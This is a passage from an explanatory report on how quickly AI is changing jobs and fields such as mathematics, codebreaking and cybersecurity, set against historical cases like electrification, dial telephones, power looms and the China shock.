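But the same pattern could appear even if technology eliminated jobs at a steady rate. Suppose technology removes 1% of an occupation's jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1% in each of nine good years and removes 9% in the tenth, a recession. Employment then stays flat for nine years and falls by 10% in the tenth.

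The 2012 version of Jaimovich and Siu's *The Trend is the Cycle* states that the decline of middle-skill jobs "is not a gradual process". The 2014 revision softens this, describing the decline as having "an important cyclical component". The main finding remained in the published version, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), which covers about 35 years and only a handful of recessions. Many routine jobs are also in industries such as manufacturing and construction, which shrink in most recessions regardless of technology. This could explain why the jobs disappeared during recessions, but not why they did not return.

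If employers postpone layoffs until a recession, a few good years with stable employment are weak evidence of how many workers AI could already replace. If job losses are instead steady, a growing economy may hide them until the next downturn. In both cases many people would lose their jobs at once, and it would be hard to tell how many lost them because of AI.

### How much the assumed pace matters

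Workers cope better with a slow change because they need time to move to other occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimated how easily Americans move between jobs that require different skills. When earlier automation spread gradually, changes in employment absorbed about two thirds of the shifts in demand for labour, and moving to other jobs made up for about half of workers' wage losses. In Fan's simulation of AI reaching the same scale by 2030, changes in employment absorbed less than a third of the shift at first, and moving made up for only about a third of the lost wages. AI also affects many occupations with similar skills, so the jobs that would best suit a displaced analyst are often affected too.

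Korinek and Suh simulated four speeds of automation. In the slowest, machines become able to do 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year, much as it has over the past century. In two others, machines can do everything after 20 years or after five, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The share of tasks left to people falls in a straight line in both cases, but in the five-year case wages collapse after about three years. This is because, with the starting stock of capital, labour stops being scarce once machines can do 82% of tasks. In the 20-year case wages rise slightly before they collapse, and growth then settles at 18% a year.

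In the fourth simulation, automation comes in a burst, but a long tail of tasks remains hard to automate. Wages collapse as in the five-year case, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. A shock to workers can therefore be sudden but temporary, although nine years is a large part of a career.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, covers 2026 to 2030 with more moderate assumptions. In its model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. Workers who lose these jobs have to search for new ones, so the model can produce unemployment as well as lower wages. The paper gives no probabilities for its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The table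 compares the modest and extreme scenarios at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI or hand to it | 20% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0 |
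| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group of occupations, compared with inside it | 17% | 4% |
| **Results** | | |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 17.9% |

Without AI, the model's economy grows by 2% a year, labour receives 60% of income and unemployment is 3.8%. The modest scenario is almost the same. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth in three and a half years. The extreme scenario is still slower than the five-year case in the 2024 paper, because AI performs only 30% of all tasks by 2030 and no physical work. The average wage ends up 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI, but cognitive workers earn 11.5% less and everyone else earns 33.6% more.

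The scenarios differ so much because their assumptions multiply. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity across the economy by

0.6 × (share of tasks affected) × (share of that work done with AI) × (gain per task)

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is a logarithm, 0.3 in the modest scenario and 0.8 in the extreme one. None of the three factors in brackets differs between the scenarios by more than a factor of three, but their product differs by a factor of twenty, 0.7% against 14%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each factor can therefore expect completely different economies.

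Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions concerns the second factor. If that factor stayed at 20% while everything else followed the extreme scenario, the productivity gain would be about 5% instead of 14%. Slow adoption would therefore reduce the shock, but the gain would still be well above that in the modest scenario.

Data from the next year would hardly distinguish the scenarios. All of them start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and handled a tenth of the work in them, and both shares then follow logistic curves. At the end of 2027, AI does about 2% of all tasks in the modest scenario and 7% in the extreme one. By the end of 2029, it does 4% and 30%. Output and employment also diverge almost entirely after 2027.

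Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year, these workers' wages move halfway toward the level that would keep them all employed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would fall by 42%. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment among them would reach 24%. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss the fall in wages.

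The supply of capital matters just as much for pay. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up between 9% below and 30% above what it would have been without AI, depending on how readily investors provide more capital.

The model leaves out some of the mechanisms most likely to make a change sudden. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs normally spend less, which causes other people to lose theirs. The model also has no recessions, so employers cannot delay layoffs until a bad year, and it has no AI-only firms that could drive firms with human workers out of business. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits important feedback between AI and research, and they regard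 its estimate of faster innovation as a lower bound.

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capability, adoption and productivity are rising, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signals. For example, a recession in 2027 could raise unemployment among office workers to the level of the extreme scenario while AI use still followed the modest one.

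## Fields that AI changed within months and fields it has changed slowly

If AI changes occupations rapidly but at different times, as Berger expects, then by late 2026 it should have transformed a few fields and barely affected most others. Mathematics, codebreaking, video game decompilation and cybercrime all changed noticeably within months. Radiology, call centres and the labour market as a whole changed slowly or not in the way people feared. But the evidence for the first group is mostly about what AI can do and who uses it, while the evidence for the second is mostly about jobs.

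### Research mathematics

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that AI models became able to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) looked at how many mathematicians use AI by checking all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of these papers, 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 5% reported using it only for things like language and typesetting, 4% stated that it had not been used, and 56% had no statement.

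The true share could therefore be anywhere from 35%, if none of the authors without a statement used AI for their mathematics, to 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35% is probably too low. Of the papers with a statement, 79% reported mathematical use, but that figure is probably too high because authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That is 15 percentage points above the count from ten weeks earlier, but AI use may not have risen by that much. The two counts may cover different fields or kinds of use, and disclosure can spread without any change in use. If 60% of papers relied on AI throughout, and the share of those papers that disclosed it rose from 58% to 83%, disclosures would rise from 35% to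 50% of all papers. De Bie himself emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement. The publisher Springer plans to require one with every new submission by the end of the year, so disclosures will probably jump again even if no more mathematicians start using AI.

Both figures show that adoption is high, but not how quickly it rose. Measuring that would require counting papers from September 2025 in the same way. Disruption is even harder to measure. Etingof and Gerovitch expect profound change in their profession within years or even months. They propose, though it is only a proposal so far, that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, because a list of papers no longer proves much about the person who wrote them.

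### Ciphers and video games

The Japanese patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In mid-October 2026 he said that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). One of the solvers, the AI engineer Carter Church, had to learn very little about codebreaking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which could have taken weeks by hand.

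In another case, the user only asked the model to try to break some unsolved messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the model picked the most promising message, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, and wrote the software that found the key.

This is good evidence of a jump in capability, but the length of the list makes the jump look larger than it is. Church points out that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers had been waiting for someone with the time. Abundant labour can clear such a backlog in weeks without being any cleverer than the people who left it. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church said. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with. A few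 of the reported solutions may also be wrong. *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that a model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a commenter linked to an attempted refutation.

Decompilation means recreating the source code of a finished program. Hobbyists do it to port old games to new machines, modify them or look for glitches, and a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. On 15 October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked their progress, announced its closure because AI had "broken" the community side of the work, as Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*. Newcomers with an AI subscription were copying half-finished projects, finishing them with AI and racing to release barely working versions. The administrator could no longer tell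 which projects were led by people.

The closure is an unusual kind of disruption, because nobody lost a salary and the number of decompiled games was rising fast. It is also a small event. The site dated only from 2024, and the closure ended its public index, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. A single administrator's decision can't show how many volunteers have given up. A monthly count of active contributors would be better evidence.

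### Cyberattacks

Among the abrupt changes, cyberattacks have the largest consequences, and Japan has the best data on them. The table shows the number of reports of unauthorised access that businesses made to Japan's privacy regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) provides the totals, with April to August calculated by subtraction.

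| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports had already tripled by September, and then it rose fivefold within weeks, which is a step change by any reasonable threshold. The rate measures disruption because each report describes harm to an organisation. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the full total is probably higher.

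It is less clear how much of the rise is due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese breaches, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools but does not give a number. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) reports that breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send email for others, are also surging. If one such supplier has fifty clients and each files a report, a single break-in adds fifty reports, so the number of reports could rise much faster than the number of attacks.

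British officials predicted a rise in cyberattacks before they saw one. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers were soon fixing flaws at record rates, but by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. That was still true on 3 November, when the head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September. Either the increase was slow at first or news of it took weeks to reach the officials who monitor attacks.

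The NCSC gave no figure for the rise but attributed it to attackers combining ready-made hacking software, which others had written to test companies' defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. On this account, criminals began in the autumn to use abilities that AI already had. AI's capabilities were also improving, and a week later the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

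Some of the resulting damage came from defenders' rushed repairs. In November, outages hit American air travel, banks and office software, and *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) traces them to a mixture of causes. The government blamed a nationwide airspace failure on the botched replacement of old copper wires. Banking executives and intelligence officials told lawmakers that rushed repairs of flaws discovered by AI had contributed to other outages. There were also real attacks, including some on supermarket refrigerators in Europe that spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. Counting every outage as an AI attack would badly overestimate the number of attacks, but an outage caused by repairing a flaw that AI exposed is still disruption caused by AI.

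### Jobs

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, radiologists are in higher demand than before and some American hospitals have backlogs of more than a month, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Hinton was more accurate about the technology, which has improved and spread without reducing radiologists' employment. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, some of which spot possible tumours or help draft reports.

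The review's explanation is that forecasters confuse a task with a job. Reading a scan is one task in a radiologist's job, which also includes comparing the scan with the patient's history, deciding how urgent the case is, telling other doctors and signing the report. The review draws on the book *Messy Jobs*, in which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that people have to perform together. An ageing population has also increased the demand for scans, so the shortage isn't purely an effect of AI. The shortage also doesn't prove that radiologists' jobs are safe, because in Korinek and Suh's model, workers on the last unautomated tasks are most valuable shortly before machines take over those tasks too.

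Call centre employment has started to fall slowly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. That is about 2% a year, and at this pace the industry would take some 35 years to lose half its jobs. Employment has fallen further relative to its earlier growth trend. For example, if it would otherwise have grown by a hypothetical 3% a year, it is now about 13% lower than it would have been.

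However, the Philippine industry association says that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both claims can be true, because the decline began in rich countries and some of their work may have moved to cheaper ones. The association's members also include firms that do other outsourced office work. Job totals also don't measure all of the harm. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved to other service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

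The best-known evidence of a faster effect concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers and after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. This pattern makes sense if AI replaces a beginner's textbook knowledge more easily than it replaces experience.

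Other researchers found nothing similar. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the American labour market as a whole had shown no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers from 2023 and 2024 to official records and ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than about 1% in eleven exposed occupations. Sceptics can also point to the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and to cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered part of this objection by showing that their result hardly changed when they excluded technology firms.

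A large loss in a small group may not show in the total. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 1% of all employees, a 13% fall among them lowers total employment by 0.13%, which no national survey would pick up. The dispute is therefore mainly about what caused the loss. In October 2026, Berger thought that AI was probably playing some role in the higher unemployment of young graduates but could not explain all of it.

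Berger also judged that AI's average effect on the labour market has been very small so far, with large parts of the economy untouched. He warned against inferring AI's influence from totals such as employment by industry, partly because AI can affect jobs without automating anything. A firm may put off hiring because it doesn't know what AI will be able to do next year, or money may flow into data centres, which need few staff, and away from businesses that need many. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured productivity gains have been smaller than executives perceive.

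Berger lists software development among the few sectors where AI has significantly changed how people work. Koebler reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products appeared in October, and that developers see job opportunities disappearing. Yet developers' share of American employment rose over the past year. Cheaper software may have led customers to order more of it, as in the example of the insurer's clerks. But the share includes developers of all ages, so it could have risen even if beginners found it harder to get a first job.

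### What the fast-changing fields have in common

The table sets the main measures side by side.

| Field | Measure | Period | Size | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New papers in two fields that report AI use for the mathematics | One week in September 2026 | 35% | Adoption |
| Ciphers | Share of Tomokiyo's list solved with AI | Mid-September to mid-October 2026 | Most | Capability |
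| Decompilation | Closure of a public index | October 2026 | One site | Disruption |
| Cyberattacks | Daily breach reports in Japan | September to mid-October 2026 | From 10 to 52 | Disruption |
| Radiology | Demand for radiologists | 2016 to 2026 | Higher | No disruption of employment |
| Call centres | Worldwide employment | December 2023 to autumn 2026 | Down 5.3% | Disruption |
| Entry-level jobs | Relative employment at ages 22 to 25, most exposed US occupations | Late 2022 to mid-2025 | Down 13% | Disruption, cause disputed |
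| Software development | Share of US employment | Year to October 2026 | Higher | No disruption of total employment |

*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) lists conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: experts have already identified the problem, the data are digital and accessible, and writing special software helps. Breen, a historian, thinks the most important condition is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. Ciphers meet all of these conditions, and their solutions are easy to check because a wrong key usually produces gibberish. In decompilation, a computer can compare the rebuilt program with the original. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked. Proofs are harder to check, but a computer can do it if someone writes them in a formal language.

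Digital work alone is not enough for AI to change a field within months. Medical scans and most call-centre conversations are digital, but no program can tell immediately whether a radiologist missed a tumour or whether a caller who hung up was satisfied.

People in the fast-changing fields also need little approval to use AI. Church needed some free evenings and a subscription, and a mathematician can try AI on a lemma without asking permission. A hospital needs approved products, and somebody has to sign the report. Attackers are the extreme case because they ignore the rules. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-assisted attacks to grow as a result.

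Much of the difference in speed depends on how much harm a failure does. An attacker can send AI agents against a thousand companies and lose almost nothing when 990 of the attempts fail. A bank whose defensive agent wrongly blocks payments for an afternoon causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. A failed attempt to break a cipher wastes some computing time, whereas a missed tumour can kill a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety slows adoption fits this pattern well, but safety is unlikely to slow people who don't care whether their tools are safe for others.

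These features explain why AI spread quickly in some fields, but not why employment held up in the others, because researchers didn't measure employment in any of the abrupt cases. Codebreakers and decompilers are mostly volunteers, and payroll data doesn't include criminals. Part of the contrast between the two groups therefore comes from using different measures. Mathematics would probably look as slow as radiology if researchers judged it by the number of professors, and radiology would look a good deal faster if they judged it by the number of approved AI products.

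### Whether these fields are typical

People noticed the abrupt cases because they were striking, which makes them poor evidence of how common such changes are. Suppose there are a thousand fields of work and leisure, and each has a 2% chance every year of an upheaval unrelated to AI, such as a new law or the bankruptcy of a big supplier. About twenty fields would then change abruptly in an ordinary year, and a journalist looking for AI stories could find four among them that seemed to fit. The cases above have explanations too specific for all of them to be coincidences, but they show only that AI can change a field within months. The slow cases have a similar problem. Radiology, for example, became famous because a forecast about it failed.

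An unbiased test would start from a list of fields compiled for another purpose, such as the O\*NET catalogue of occupations. Researchers would pick fields from it at random, giving larger occupations a higher chance of selection so that three million nurses counted for more than a few dozen codebreakers. They would decide in advance what size of change counts as abrupt. Then they would measure capability, use and employment monthly in every field and publish the results for all of them, including those where nothing changed. They would also need the same figures for a period before 2020, to learn how often occupations change abruptly without AI.

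Such a sample could be fairly small. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen fields had changed abruptly, the true share would most likely be between 2% and 11%. If none had, it would very likely be below about 4%. Either result would be better evidence of the pace of change across the economy than another dozen striking stories. But a sample of occupations would miss cybercrime, because its victims work in every field and the criminals do not fill in surveys. Crime, hobbies and public services would need separate samples.

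De Bie's count of mathematics papers is a small example of the right method. He took every paper from one week in two fields and reported those that didn't mention AI as well as those that did. However, he chose the fields himself, because he follows them for his research. Someone could extend the count to every branch of mathematics and then to physics, biology and economics, where researchers also post papers online before publication. Older papers are still available, so the same person could also count them month by month to find out when the rise began.

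## What earlier technologies did

People have used AI widely for only about four years, so we don't yet know the later part of its adoption curve. Both sides of the dispute cite older technologies, for which we know the whole curve. Many of these technologies brought both a slow change and a sudden one, so the same history can often support either side.

### Electricity in factories

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1919. Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes. He blamed the delay mainly on factories, which were slow to convert because replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable.

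*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories converted from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners at first kept this layout and used electric motors to turn sections of the shaft. The large gains came later, when owners gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts, a factory could be a light single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the others. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities cut their prices during the First World War.

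Output per unit of capital and labour in American manufacturing rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929. For about three decades before that, it had grown by less than 1% a year, or at most about 35% in total. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Electrification is therefore an example of rapid change after a long delay, with many factories reorganising in the same ten years.

Industries had several reasons to change together. Cheap power reached most of them at about the same time, and the 1920s were a good decade for investment. Labour had also become 50% to 70% more expensive relative to other prices, which David and Wright link to the end of mass immigration from Europe. The rise in labour costs had little to do with electricity, so electric motors account for only part of the surge.

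Countries that electrified later did so faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as much as American ones. British firms could copy methods others had already worked out, although their productivity rose less than that of American firms. AI could follow the same pattern. The first hospitals to reorganise around it might take many years, and the rest might copy them in a few.

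### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. Preparing a city took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in the city immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

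The national change to dial telephones took almost sixty years, until 1978. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. By 1930, 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, yet the number of operators in the telephone industry had risen from 135,000 to 182,000 over the previous decade because people were making so many more calls. The national total therefore made automation look like no threat to operators.

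In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, an earlier paper, Feigenbaum and Gross asked why AT&T took so long to automate the narrow task of connecting calls. Almost everything else the company did depended on how operators worked, so it had to change the rest of the business too. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets, because manual switching was most burdensome in big cities. When a town with 10,000 subscribers gains one more, operators have to be able to make 10,000 new connections. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* uses this history to explain why firms may be slow to adopt AI.

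The change hurt the operators themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, using online family trees because many had married and changed their names. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about a third less likely to still have that job. Those over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all, and the women who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

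Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were just as likely to find work as those who entered before it. Many became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Some of the secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers. This adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

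The result for newcomers is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI. The switch removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, at a time when offices were hiring many typists, whereas AI affects many similar occupations at once. The disputed payroll evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggests a worse outcome for newcomers, since young workers fared worse than older ones.

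### Hand-loom weavers

The power loom improved steadily for decades, but its effect on weavers was much less steady. In the 1780s, spinning machines made yarn cheap, and demand for weavers soared. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates that Britain had close to 250,000 hand-loom weavers at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. From the late 1790s until the end of the Napoleonic Wars, they usually earned well above a labourer's wage.

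Those earnings encouraged inventors to replace the hand weavers. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent a fortune on it, but never made it profitable. William Horrocks patented the first profitable one in 1803. The table gives Allen's figures for how many times per minute the shuttle crossed the loom, allowing for stoppages. A good hand weaver managed about 65.

| Date | Power loom, crossings per minute |
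|---|---|
| 1803 | 35 |
| About 1820 | 65 |
| After 1822 | 76 |
| 1836 | 100 |
| 1842 | 130 |
| 1860 | 200 |

Horrocks's loom was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver, but it could still compete. Factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. One factory worker with an assistant could soon run two looms, and mill owners paid the women who did this less than hand weavers earned. If hand weavers had earned less, such a slow machine would not have been worth using until inventors had spent much more on improving it. High pay made weavers attractive to replace with machines, just as high salaries make programmers and lawyers attractive to replace with AI.

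Hand-loom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Knowable Magazine reports that weavers' family earnings in two Lancashire towns fell by half in the five years from 1814. Power looms probably can't explain most of this early fall. Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton industry counts only about 14,000 power looms in Britain in 1820. Using Allen's figures for speeds and working hours, these did the work of roughly 20,000 hand weavers, less than a tenth of the total. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so a great many workers had also taken it up during the boom years.

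Power looms became decisive afterwards. Baines counts about 100,000 of them in 1833. The statistician George Henry Wood estimates that cotton still had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in 1830 but only about 43,000 in 1850. Pay collapsed before jobs did, as in Imas and colleagues' model of competition between human and AI firms. Many weavers stayed in the trade for years at very low pay because they had few alternatives, so a count of jobs in 1825 would have missed most of the damage.

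### The China shock

The "China shock" came from trade, not technology, but it is the best-studied recent example of concentrated job loss. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports grew by 30% a year until 2006. *The gains will be substantial* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes 59.3% of the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost between 2001 and 2019 to competition from China. Manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in that period, so Chinese competition accounted for about 2.4 million. That is less than 2% of American employment, spread over almost two decades, and American employers lay off more people than that in two ordinary months.

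The national figures hid severe local losses. *The China Shock* (2016), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local labour markets with different levels of exposure to Chinese imports. It found that in the most exposed places, wages and labour force participation stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade. Few workers moved to other industries or regions, although economists had expected them to.

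*Places versus People* (2025), a later paper by the same three economists and colleagues, found that total employment in these places more than recovered after 2010. Most of the recovery came from people who had been too young to work when the shock hit, and many of the new jobs were in low-paid services. As in the cities that switched to dial telephones, most of the original workers did not regain what they had lost, even though the place recovered.

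Economists disagree about whether AI will repeat this. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said in May 2026 that AI was "following the same playbook". He meant it as good news, because cheap Chinese parts helped many American businesses grow and overall unemployment stayed low. Autor rejects the parallel because he expects AI to affect particular functions within jobs across many industries and regions. He also says that Chinese competition only hurt American manufacturers, whereas AI will make many firms more productive.

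The original China shock brought national gains while hurting particular workers, so Slok's point about national gains is little guide to how particular workers will fare. Autor's second point applies to firms that adopt AI, but a translation agency that loses its clients to an AI-only competitor would be in much the same position as a furniture factory in 2003. His first point is harder to answer. If the losses are spread across the country, no single town will be hit as hard, but displaced workers will also have fewer unaffected places to move to.

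### Remote work and online shopping

Remote work spread abruptly without a jump in what the technology could do. Office workers had had laptops, broadband and video calls for years, but most employers expected them to come in. Then governments closed offices in March 2020. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023), by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, reports that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid full working days in 2019, more than 60% in May 2020 and about 28% in mid-2023.

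The 2023 share was four times the 2019 share and ten times the share in the mid-1990s, so the share had grown about two and a half times in the quarter-century before the pandemic. At that rate, a fourfold rise would have taken some 36 years, but it took four. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of about 32 years.

Barrero, Bloom and Davis say remote work lasted because it went better than people had expected, firms and workers had bought equipment for it, and the stigma largely disappeared. Coordination probably mattered too. A person who joins a meeting by video is at a disadvantage if everyone else is in the room, but not if everyone joins by video. No single employee could have moved everyone to video, and few managers had wanted to try it.

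Online shopping also jumped in 2020, but most of the jump was temporary. According to the US Census Bureau, it rose from about 11% of retail sales in 2019 to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020. By 2022 it was between 14% and 15%, close to what it would have been if it had kept growing by about one percentage point a year, as it had before the pandemic. Shoppers could already buy online, so most of those who preferred it were probably already doing so, and the others went back to shops when they reopened.

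Mistaking such a jump for a permanent change can be expensive. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, expanded because it assumed that online retail had moved ahead by five or even ten years. In July 2022 it cut about a tenth of its staff, and its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, admitted that the assumption had been wrong.

The difference between the two cases suggests that a sudden rise in AI use is more likely to last if people had been waiting for one another to start, or if a rule or habit had kept them from trying something that works. It is less likely to last if they are using AI only because the usual option is temporarily unavailable.

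### How long countries take to adopt a technology

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Countries adopted newer technologies faster. The average lag was over a century for steamships and motor ships, and less than twenty years for personal computers.

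Part of this shortening could be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 could not have a measured lag of more than thirty years, however slowly the last countries adopted it. But the trend is large, and it is consistent with improvements in transport and communications.

Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start using a technology, while falling further behind in how much they use it. AI has already reached first use faster than any earlier technology, as adoption lags (the delays before countries start using a technology) would suggest. But these lags do not show how soon a country's firms and public services will use AI intensively.

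### How often technology jumps

In the broadest search for sudden progress, AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridges to chess programs. It found 63 events that each put a trend at least ten years ahead of its past rate, but many of those trends were too irregular for the jump to mean much. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a hundred years ahead.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
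|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
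| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a minimum mass of material to work at all, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars building them. But they may not have been better value than ordinary explosives at first, so whether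 even this case counts as a jump depends on the measure.

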